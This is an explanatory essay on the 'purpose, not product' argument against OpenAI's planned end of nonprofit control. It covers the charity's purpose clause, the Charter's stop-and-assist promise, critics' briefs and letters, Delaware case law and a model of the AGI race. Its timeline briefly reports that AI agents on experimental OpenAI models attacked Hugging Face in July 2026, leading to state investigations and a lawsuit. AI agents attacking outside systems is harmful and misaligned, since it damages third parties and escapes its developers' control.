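# The "purpose, not product" argument against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

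## What is OpenAI's charitable purpose, and what did the company propose to change?

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its founding charity's control of its business, saying it could not otherwise raise the money to compete. Critics replied that the charity's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, not to build it first. If they are right, the need to keep up with rivals cannot by itself justify ending the charity's control.

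Much of the dispute depends on a few sentences about AGI in OpenAI's documents, some of which are more binding than others. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

### The purpose clause, in 2015 and 2020

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit that took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. A Delaware charity states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's original certificate is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's registry of charities. The certificate gave the nonprofit's specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI. It added that the technology would benefit the public and that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public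 benefit when applicable." Another article "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to these purposes.

The nonprofit amended the certificate in April 2020. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations reproduced the new clause in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to California's attorney general. The specific purpose is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity ..." The corporation "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely, which includes studying its effects on society. The amendment replaced the open-source pledge with a commitment to "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable.

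The rewrite changed the charity's purpose from an activity to an outcome. Under the 2015 wording, a charity that paid for AI research and shared the results had largely fulfilled its purpose. Since 2020, the test has been whether AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. But the new clause names research as a means to that end, so OpenAI can fairly claim that frontier research falls within its purpose. Neither version requires the nonprofit to build AGI or mentions building it first.

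The coalition also criticized the 2020 amendment itself. It argued that OpenAI could not lawfully spend money donated under the old clause on the purpose stated in the new one, though it conceded that open-source AI raises its own concerns.

The purpose in OpenAI's certificate is often confused with the mission statement that charities report each year on a federal tax form. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces OpenAI's tax-form statements. For 2022 and 2023, the mission was "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity." For 2024, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" and adopted the certificate's phrase about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, took the deletion as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. He may be right, but the tax form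 does not set the legal purpose, and the certificate had included the newer phrase since 2020. If anything, the old tax-form wording supports OpenAI's position more than its critics', because it made building the technology the mission.

### What the purpose requires, and who can enforce it

A charity's directors must serve its stated purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." That case is central to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California from law professors, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. The letter also cites the rule that an act posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal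 powers. Approval by directors with no personal stake does not make such an act valid.

Humanity cannot enforce this duty in court itself, but under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. Delaware News (2025), the state's press service, identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." California's attorney general has a similar role. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites the state's power to supervise charities that hold assets or do business in California, including those chartered elsewhere.

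Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explains that directors who want to put a charity's existing assets to a new purpose need a court's approval, with the attorney general taking part. Under this doctrine, called *cy pres*, the old purpose must have become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new one must be reasonably close to it. As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI's position was that it was changing its activities but not its purpose, in which case the test would not apply.

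### The Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a single page of principles for carrying out the mission. Both sides of the dispute rely on the Charter, although it is not part of the certificate of incorporation.

In its Charter, OpenAI undertakes to try to build safe AGI directly, but it also counts the mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome." Under the heading of technical leadership, it says that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. OpenAI is also concerned that a late race to AGI could leave no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI therefore commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project", a promise known as the stop-and-assist commitment.

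The last promise leaves OpenAI room for judgment. The company would work out the specifics case by case, and its example of a typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned. Still, the promise is hard to reconcile with a mission of winning. But the cutting-edge passage gives OpenAI a reason to compete, because a company that falls far behind may have little influence over how AGI turns out, and keeping up costs money.

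### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI had received about $137 million in cash donations, by its own later count (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. So that March it announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board controlled it (OpenAI, 2019).

The company capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial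 stake."

The caps were high. Drawing on press reports, the *Petition* put Microsoft's share at 75 percent of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49 percent up to a cap of apparently $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive 2 percent during this time. It stood to gain mainly from profits beyond the caps, if AGI made OpenAI more valuable than any existing company. OpenAI had designed the structure for that possibility.

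Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended these arrangements in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman told the senators that the "unusual structure" kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission, and listed the safeguards:

- The nonprofit was the principal entity and fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary.
- Each director had to further the mission of safe, broadly beneficial AGI, and the principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors."
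- A majority of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity.
- Binding commitments capped profits, with all residual value going to the nonprofit.
- AGI itself was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern."

The contract with OpenAI's largest investor backed up the last item. Microsoft's license covered only technology that fell short of AGI.

### The plan of December 2024

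On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and adopt OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. It would also "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", the provision that started the dispute.

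The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the PBC, at a valuation that independent financial advisers would determine. OpenAI predicted that this would make it "one of the best resourced non-profits in history." The nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer direct the development of AGI. OpenAI's main explanation was that it now needed capital at a scale where investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

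In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that, according to press reports cited in the *Petition*, would convert the money into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said that many potential investors had stayed out of recent rounds because of its structure.

The largest condition came in March 2025. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a funding round worth up to $40 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances. Half of the round, $20 billion, therefore depended on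 restructuring. Under these terms, OpenAI would not receive that money if it missed the deadline, although Chan Loui described it as money OpenAI might have to return.

In finance, a waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to the people with claims on them. SoftBank's published condition concerns that order, and the caps were part of it. The announcement does not require the nonprofit to stop appointing directors or give up control. The private agreement may have included other terms, but the public ones show pressure to simplify how profits are distributed, which is not obviously the same as pressure to change who controls the company.

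### How a PBC director's duties differ

| | Director of the nonprofit | Director of a Delaware PBC, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Governing duty | Advance the charitable purpose | Balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit |
| Weight of investors' returns | Count only so far as they help the purpose | Count in their own right |
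| Who can enforce the duty | The attorneys general, for the public | Shareholders |

Suppose a new model is ready for release, a rival is about to launch, and the safety team wants three more months. A director of the nonprofit may consider the revenue lost by waiting, but only for its effect on the mission. A PBC director must weigh shareholders' losses for their own sake, and could lawfully decide either to release the model or to wait.

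Enforcement widens the gap because, as Not for Private Gain points out, the members of the public whom a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue its directors for neglecting them. Shareholders can, and they usually have a financial reason to want directors to favor returns. These are default rules, however. In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not for Private Gain noted that a PBC can write into its certificate that its mission comes first, much as OpenAI's existing company had done in its operating agreement. The December plan did not include such a term.

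### Timeline

- December 27, 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan. The same day, in Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), the AI policy group asks to be heard in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's federal suit against OpenAI.
- December 30, 2024: Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, tells the same court that her office is investigating the restructuring, as Law360 reports in *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).
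- March 4, 2025: The court denies Musk a preliminary injunction against the restructuring.
- March 31, 2025: SoftBank signs its agreement to invest up to $40 billion.
- April 9, 2025: The coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitions California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.
- April 11, 2025: Former OpenAI employees seek to file an amicus brief, a non-party's filing to help the court, in *Musk v. Altman*.
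- April 14, 2025: Bonta's office declines to join Musk's suit, according to Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.
- April 2025: The signatories of *Not for Private Gain* publish their open letter.
- May 5, 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- October 27, 2025: California's memorandum with OpenAI sets conditions for the revised restructuring.
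- October 28, 2025: Delaware announces the end of its review, and OpenAI completes the restructuring.
- December 26, 2025: SoftBank makes its final payment, which it records in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).
- May 2026: The trial of *Musk v. Altman* ends in a verdict.
- June 2026: OpenAI files confidentially to go public, and 42 state attorneys general are investigating it days later, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.
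- July 2026: AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.
- September 9, 2026: AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board, an appointment that critics discuss in their *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).
- November 2, 2026: Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Delaware has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.
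- By mid-November 2026: California sues the nonprofit and the PBC over the attack, in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.
- December 4, 2026: EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the nonprofit's holdings at the end of 2025.

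## How does the argument work, and who made it?

The critics' case is an argument about means and ends, and it has five steps:

1. The nonprofit's legal purpose is an outcome: AGI that benefits all of humanity.
2. Building AGI is one means to that outcome. Helping someone else build it well is another.
3. Nonprofit control keeps the means subordinate to the end, because the board must put the purpose ahead of profit and can direct the business accordingly.
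4. Competitiveness serves the purpose only indirectly, by giving OpenAI more influence over how AGI turns out.
5. So a gain in competitiveness cannot by itself justify giving up control.

Not for Private Gain says competitive advantage "might be a relevant factor" but is "not a sufficient reason to restructure." A stronger version of the argument would treat competitiveness as irrelevant because the purpose clause doesn't mention winning. That would be hard to reconcile with the Charter, in which OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge to be effective. Not for Private Gain also argues that any remedy should fit the problem. OpenAI had complained that investors found its profit caps unfamiliar, but the paper says OpenAI never explained why simplifying the caps meant removing the nonprofit's control.

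An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the two versions. Suppose OpenAI has a 30 percent chance of reaching AGI first, and AGI would go well 80 percent of the time if a nonprofit-controlled OpenAI built it and 65 percent of the time if a rival did. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 69.5 percent. Suppose restructuring raises OpenAI's chance of being first to 40 percent. If losing nonprofit control cuts the 80 percent to 70, the overall chance falls to 67 percent, even though OpenAI has become more competitive. If it cuts the 80 percent only to 78, the overall chance rises to 70.2 percent, and restructuring is the right choice. The strong version rules out this last case, while the letter's version allows for it but requires OpenAI to show that it is the real one.

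### The evidence for each step

Step 1 is the hardest to dispute because it relies on the certificate's words. Not for Private Gain notes that Delaware courts read a certificate much as they read a contract. They apply its plain meaning and turn to outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous.

The critics' best evidence for step 2 comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of its founders. In April 2019 he said on a podcast, in remarks quoted in the letter, that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" and that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it." Under the Charter, too, OpenAI fulfills its mission if it helps others succeed. OpenAI was also wary of commerce then. In a July 2019 announcement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company wrote that a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus." It licensed technology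 to Microsoft instead.

Step 2 is also where the text helps OpenAI most, because AI research is the only means that the purpose clause names. Critics can correctly answer that the word "including" leaves room for other means, and that "funding" research could cover research at someone else's laboratory. But directors who believe that frontier research now costs tens of billions of dollars are still acting within the purpose when they try to raise that money.

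The mission OpenAI used to state on its tax forms, to build AI, is also awkward for the critics. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) quotes it to show that safety was part of the mission. In September 2026, the organizers of Not for Private Gain complained that OpenAI still sometimes describes its mission as building AGI.

The evidence for step 3 comes largely from OpenAI's leaders. In 2019 someone on the forum Hacker News asked Brockman why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, the form it would propose five years later. Brockman replied, in a post that Not for Private Gain cites, that OpenAI had needed to "custom-write rules", including "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit." Encode found a similar admission in text messages that OpenAI had published. Altman wrote in October 2022 that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed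 for safety", a risk that shareholders in an ordinary company do not face.

These statements show that OpenAI's leaders thought nonprofit control mattered, but not that it worked. The letter lists hurried safety tests and a broken promise of computing power for safety research, all from years when the nonprofit was in charge. The signatories respond in a footnote that if OpenAI has strayed from an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it. That is a fair legal answer, but it leaves open how much protection the public was getting.

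Step 4 is true but incomplete, because something indirect can still be important. If the Charter is right about the need to be at the cutting edge, the value of nonprofit control depends on the business staying competitive. The signatories come close to accepting this when they describe OpenAI's founding strategy as trying to build AGI while putting the mission first, on the ground that nobody is better placed to make AGI safe than the organization building it.

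Altman and Brockman now claim a more direct benefit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They write that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." If they are right, humanity gains from having several strong AI companies, and OpenAI serves its purpose partly by being one of them. But that would not show that humanity gains from OpenAI being first.

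### A test case: the careful rival

The stop-and-assist commitment is the clearest test of what OpenAI's purpose requires. In a hypothetical case, a rival with a good safety record has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI is a year behind, and investors are offering it $40 billion that would let it catch up.

If OpenAI's purpose is a good outcome, it should stop racing and offer the rival its researchers, computing power and safety work. The rival's 60 percent chance exceeds the Charter's typical threshold for doing so. If the purpose is for OpenAI itself to build beneficial AGI, it should accept the money and speed up. The rival's caution would then matter only because it might make the rival easier to overtake.

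If the rival is careless, the disagreement disappears, because a nonprofit that cares only about the outcome also has good reason to compete. The practical effect of the commitment therefore depends on whether OpenAI regards anyone else as careful. Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI thought the other frontier companies were not aligned with its mission and, if so, why.

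Critics disagreed about how restructuring would affect the promise. Encode asked how a company "required to seek a return for investors" could legally stop competing and help another business. This overstates the legal constraint, because a PBC's directors could decide that helping the rival struck the right balance between the interests of shareholders and the public.

The former employees made a better argument in their brief, which The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes. They wrote that a restructured OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to stopping, because its shareholders would have reason to want it to "race ahead to catch up." Credibility matters before AGI arrives because a rival that doubts the promise has less reason to share its progress with OpenAI, or to slow down for safety when OpenAI is close behind. In 2023, Altman had also named the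 ability to stop and assist as a benefit of nonprofit control.

The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. The organizers of Not for Private Gain said OpenAI had by then given little public indication of how it viewed the obligation, and they asked it to report what it had done to prepare.

### Encode's brief: control as an asset

Encode, a youth-led group with more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, supported Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring while the lawsuit continued. Encode wrote mainly about the public interest, which judges weigh when they decide such requests.

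The argument's most original claim is that control over AGI's development is itself a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Encode based this claim on OpenAI's own forecasts. Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once." OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Encode called the nonprofit's control "priceless", arguing that no sum could compensate for giving it up if money might lose its meaning.

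The argument is only as strong as those forecasts. Someone who expects AGI to be a valuable but fairly ordinary technology can put a price on controlling a company that makes it. OpenAI could hardly make that objection while telling investors that AGI will be extraordinary.

### The former employees' brief: what staff were told

On April 11, 2025, twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024 asked to file their own brief, which the judge later declined to accept. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School represented them. They argued from experience, whereas Encode had argued from the value of AGI. They wrote that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*.

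They described nonprofit control as a recruiting tool. The Decoder reports that some staff turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep development ethical. According to Firstpost, Altman told an all-hands meeting around the end of 2020 that the nonprofit's governance was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term profit. If staff did choose OpenAI because of nonprofit control, the company had already received their work in return for its promise.

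Todor Markov, one of the twelve former employees, added a declaration that both supports and weakens the argument. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quotes Markov's view that the Charter was a "smoke screen" that attracted idealists "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth." This is damaging evidence that OpenAI broke faith, but if the Charter never checked anything, the public had less to lose from the restructuring. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, though he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose money if Musk won.

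### The open letter: six safeguards and no price

The letter of April 2025 is the fullest statement of the argument, and the only one of the three that directly addresses competitiveness. The attorneys general could act on it without waiting for Musk's case. Its signatories included three Nobel laureates (the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton), the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, and ten former OpenAI employees. The three groups of critics overlapped. Lessig signed the letter, as did five of the twelve former employees and Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer on Encode's brief.

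The signatories of Not for Private Gain listed six safeguards that they believed OpenAI then had, and judged whether each would survive the December plan:

| Safeguard | Would it survive? |
|---|---|
| The charitable purpose comes before profit | No |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | No |
| The nonprofit owns all profits above the investors' caps | "Rumored no" |
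| Independent directors hold a majority on the board | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | "No by default" |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown |

Only the first two verdicts are an unqualified no. The others depend on press reports, inference or OpenAI's silence, so they remain open questions. But the first two matter most, because the plan expressly moved control to a company whose directors would answer to shareholders.

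The signatories agreed with Encode that no price would be enough, but their reason was more practical. They wrote that money could in principle buy influence over AGI, but no longer as much as the nonprofit already had. They cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about a charitable trust with a controlling stake in Hershey Foods, in which the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. They also doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit would receive any premium. Under the plan, the nonprofit would exchange its existing claim on profits for shares, and OpenAI had put no value on the control the nonprofit was giving up.

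In their best-known comparison, a charity devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology controls the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. In 1943 it sells that control to a for-profit company so that it can pursue other charitable work. However good that work was, the charity would have abandoned its purpose when it mattered most. The comparison works well against OpenAI's promise to fund health care, education and science, but less well on competition, since the Manhattan Project had no American rivals and OpenAI has several. A charity that controlled one of five bomb projects and feared falling behind for lack of money would face a harder choice. In a 2015 email, Altman had himself proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

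The signatories objected that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard, had benefited from the promise, and now wanted to drop it under the kind of pressure it was meant to withstand. Their argument doesn't assume that a company cannot build AGI responsibly, as they noted in a footnote.

### Oberly v. Kirby: a strong rule from a case the directors won

Encode and the letter's signatories both relied on the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The case concerned a family foundation whose main asset was stock in Alleghany. In 1985 the foundation's four directors, who all owned Alleghany stock, approved a deal to trade the foundation's shares back to Alleghany for shares in American Express. Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal as unfair to the charity. The court found the deal fair and ruled for the directors.

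The court wrote in its opinion that judges cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by people who run charities. But the same passage contains the special duty and the rule against acts that pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals. OpenAI's critics needed the restructuring to count as such a threat, because the courts would leave a merely unwise decision alone.

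The foundation's purposes were broad: religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational. It held investments and gave away the proceeds, so the Delaware Supreme Court concluded that exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value did not substantially affect its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit also proposed an exchange, and if its purpose were good works in general, the case would favor OpenAI. The first three steps of the critics' argument distinguish the two situations. If the nonprofit's purpose concerns AGI in particular, and it serves that purpose through control, then giving up control threatens the purpose however valuable the shares are. Encode's theory offers a second way to distinguish the case, because the duty covers a charity's assets as well as its goals.

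Two details of the opinion are less helpful to the critics. First, the burden of proof depends on who approves the deal. Directors with a personal interest in a deal must prove that it is entirely fair, but if independent directors approve it, the burden falls, at the very least, on the attorney general. This helps explain why the letter's signatories wanted to know which OpenAI directors might receive shares. Second, the court's statement that independent approval cannot save a deal that clearly threatens a charity's purpose comes from a footnote about a situation that was not before the court.

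One side of the Kirby family relied on a 1966 letter in which their father hoped that later generations would take an interest in managing the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal weight because he could have written that wish into the foundation's documents but had not. OpenAI's purpose clause does not mention control of a business, and much of the evidence for step 3 comes from interviews, testimony and staff meetings. Critics can still use Altman's and Brockman's words to show that removing control was dangerous, but they would have more trouble using them to read a requirement of control into the certificate.

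### Cy pres: has the purpose become impracticable?

The legal doctrine of cy pres lets a charity change its purpose on four grounds. Chan Loui thought OpenAI could argue only one of them, that its purpose had become "impracticable," because its managers said they could not fund the pursuit of AGI while the nonprofit kept control.

Her answer depends on what the purpose is. If it is to build AGI first, a shortage of capital could well make it impracticable. But if it is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, OpenAI could continue more slowly and carefully. AI experts worried about existential risk saw that slower pace as the point of having a nonprofit in charge. Chan Loui thought the overriding purpose was "not to be the first to develop AGI", so lack of money did not meet the test.

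Whether the test applies at all is less certain. Cy pres developed as a way to save charitable trusts. When a restriction on a gift stops working, a court traditionally tries to work out what the donor would have wanted (Brody 2004). OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, and corporations can have more freedom than trusts. Katz (2005), in *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations*, quotes a provision that would let a charity other than a trust use its assets, except restricted gifts, "for any pre- or post-amendment purpose". Under such a rule, OpenAI might lawfully amend its purpose and keep most of its wealth.

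OpenAI did not try to do so, maintaining that only its activities would change. Chan Loui thought this was plausible for a charity with general aims, but not for OpenAI, whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI. To apply cy pres, a court would have to agree with her that giving up control changed OpenAI's purpose. Critics would need to show less under *Oberly*, only that giving up control threatened the purpose OpenAI still had.

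## How does OpenAI reply, and how strong are the replies?

OpenAI has defended its restructuring in blog posts, court filings and a 13-page letter to California's attorney general. Its lawyers sent the letter on May 15, 2025, in response to the coalition's April petition. OpenAI had dropped its plan to end nonprofit control ten days earlier, so the letter does not always defend the plan that critics had attacked.

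### Without capital, OpenAI would fall behind

OpenAI first argues that donations could not pay for the computing power it needs. According to OpenAI's letter, training GPT-3 in 2020 took more than 17,000 times as much computing as training GPT-1 had two years earlier. Its lawyers wrote that without more money, OpenAI would be overtaken by far richer companies "with no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI". By 2025 Google had committed $75 billion to AI, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. By the Charter's reasoning, OpenAI would also lose its influence over AGI if it fell behind.

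Altman told the jury in May 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Outside observers largely agree that a nonprofit would have struggled to do so. By 2017 everyone involved accepted that OpenAI needed vastly more capital to compete with Google, according to California Insider. A nonprofit OpenAI probably could not attract enough funding to cover its losses, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Gadinis, a commentator quoted in *Could The Musk V. Altman Trial Change The AI Race* (2026), blamed "a form that could no longer pay its own bills."

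All of this shows that OpenAI needed investors, but not that those investors had to be free of the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had already arranged to take investors in 2019, and Chan Loui puts the investment it attracted under the capped-profit structure at more than $20 billion. At the trial, Microsoft's lawyer described a "virtuous cycle" in which capital brought success and success created demand for more capital, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Much of that cycle took place while the nonprofit was in full control. Gadinis left open whether OpenAI's response to its funding problem had preserved the mission.

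OpenAI's most specific evidence is its statement that many potential investors declined to take part in recent rounds. In the letter, OpenAI attributes this to the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", a complaint about shares and not obviously about the board. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who published the letter's contents in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, pointed out that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors decline, but their absence would then be weak evidence of a capital shortage.

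Lovely also reports that when OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed." If nonprofit control had never bothered SoftBank, the December plan would have given it up unnecessarily. Alternatively, SoftBank may have thought the remaining control was too weak to matter, which would support the critics' complaints about the revised plan.

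Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, a blog post from March 2025, gives a better explanation of why control itself might put investors off. It suggests that the board frightened investors when it fired Altman in November 2023. The friendlier directors who took over still had a legal duty to put humanity above shareholders. OpenAI made a milder version of this point in December 2024, when it complained that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission."

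*Not for Private Gain* answered that the board could already consider those interests as long as it didn't compromise OpenAI's purpose. If that limit is what investors disliked, nonprofit control was costing OpenAI money because it was a real constraint.

In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published on May 5, Altman wrote that profit caps made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies." In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Lovely objected that if no company will earn trillions, the caps would never take effect and investors would have little reason to fight them.

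Investors may have disliked the complexity. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* found at least 11 Delaware companies registered to OpenAI. It also noted that Delaware's PBC law was nearly six years old when OpenAI said in 2019 that it knew of no existing structure that struck the right balance.

### Humanity is better off if OpenAI, or America, gets there first

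More capital helps humanity only if it is good for OpenAI to develop AGI before its competitors. OpenAI's founders thought from the start that it was. In a 2015 email, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The May 2025 letter extends this concern to other companies, warning that a few people and firms with no charitable mission could end up controlling AGI.

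The letter's example is xAI, which it calls a PBC that "does not have a charitable mission." Ten days earlier, Altman had cited xAI and Anthropic as evidence that the PBC had become the standard form for AGI companies. If being a PBC does not make xAI safe for humanity, it would not have made OpenAI safe either. Unlike xAI, OpenAI's PBC was going to adopt the nonprofit's mission, but it would have had no duty to put that mission first.

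The signatories of Not for Private Gain doubted that OpenAI's conduct made it the best choice to build AGI. Relying mostly on press reports, they listed these lapses:

- OpenAI had made its safety testing less thorough, and had rushed tests to meet a product's release date.
- It had promised 20 percent of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety, then broken the promise.
- It had supported AI regulation in public and lobbied against it in private.
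- Altman had said that it might soon be important to limit the world's computing power, while trying to arrange trillions of dollars of new computing infrastructure.
- OpenAI had pressured departing employees into very restrictive agreements not to criticize it.

The list is damaging, but it leaves out how Google, Meta and xAI behaved in the same years, so it cannot show that OpenAI was worse. The signatories' stronger point is that the nonprofit's duty to humanity was the most important difference between OpenAI and its rivals, so the restructuring would have removed the best reason for wanting OpenAI to win.

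The strength of this reply also depends a good deal on which rival would win instead. Anthropic, for example, had its own safeguard, which Astral Codex Ten described in 2025. A trust with no duty to investors could pick three of the company's five directors, although a supermajority of shareholders could overrule the trust. Someone who trusts that arrangement would worry less about OpenAI losing to Anthropic than about it losing to xAI.

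OpenAI's argument about China does not depend on these comparisons among American companies. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. In his May letter, Altman wrote that he wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI." Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be disastrous could accept an American winner even if it were quite careless.

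But OpenAI is not the only American company at the frontier. The signatories suggested that if an American victory was essential, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer or to the government. They also warned that a profit-driven OpenAI might work against American interests, as they believed Nvidia was doing by lobbying for looser limits on chip exports to China.

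Handing everything over would be drastic, and it might not help, since several strong American labs could have a better chance than one. Researchers might also refuse to move. Still, the suggestion exposes a gap in OpenAI's reasoning. Restructuring might raise OpenAI's chance of winning mostly by lowering Google's or Anthropic's, which would do little for America's chance against China.

### A model of the race

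A general version of the earlier example shows what OpenAI would have to establish. Its numbers are also invented, and its values run from 0 (the worst outcome for humanity) to 100 (the best).

- p is OpenAI's chance of being first if the nonprofit keeps control, and q is its chance if the nonprofit gives up control.
- Vc is the value to humanity if OpenAI wins with nonprofit control.
- Vn is the value if OpenAI wins without it.
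- Vr is the value if a rival wins.

With nonprofit control, the expected value is pVc + (1 − p)Vr. Without it, the expected value is qVn + (1 − q)Vr. Restructuring therefore serves the purpose only if

q(Vn − Vr) > p(Vc − Vr).

Each side of the inequality multiplies OpenAI's chance of winning by its edge, meaning how much better its victory would be than a rival's. Suppose restructuring raises OpenAI's chance of winning from 0.3 (p) to 0.4 (q), a rival's victory is worth 50 (Vr), and OpenAI's victory without restructuring is worth 80 (Vc). The right-hand side is 0.3 × (80 − 50), or 9. For the left-hand side, 0.4 × (Vn − 50), to be larger, the value of a restructured OpenAI's victory (Vn) must exceed 72.5. OpenAI's edge could therefore fall from 30 points to 22.5, a loss of a quarter, before restructuring became a mistake.

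That fraction depends only on how much restructuring improves OpenAI's chances. If q stays at 0.4, the requirement changes with p as follows:

| Chance of winning with nonprofit control (p) | Share of its edge OpenAI must keep | Vn must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 75% | 72.5 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 65 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 57.5 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 51.5 |

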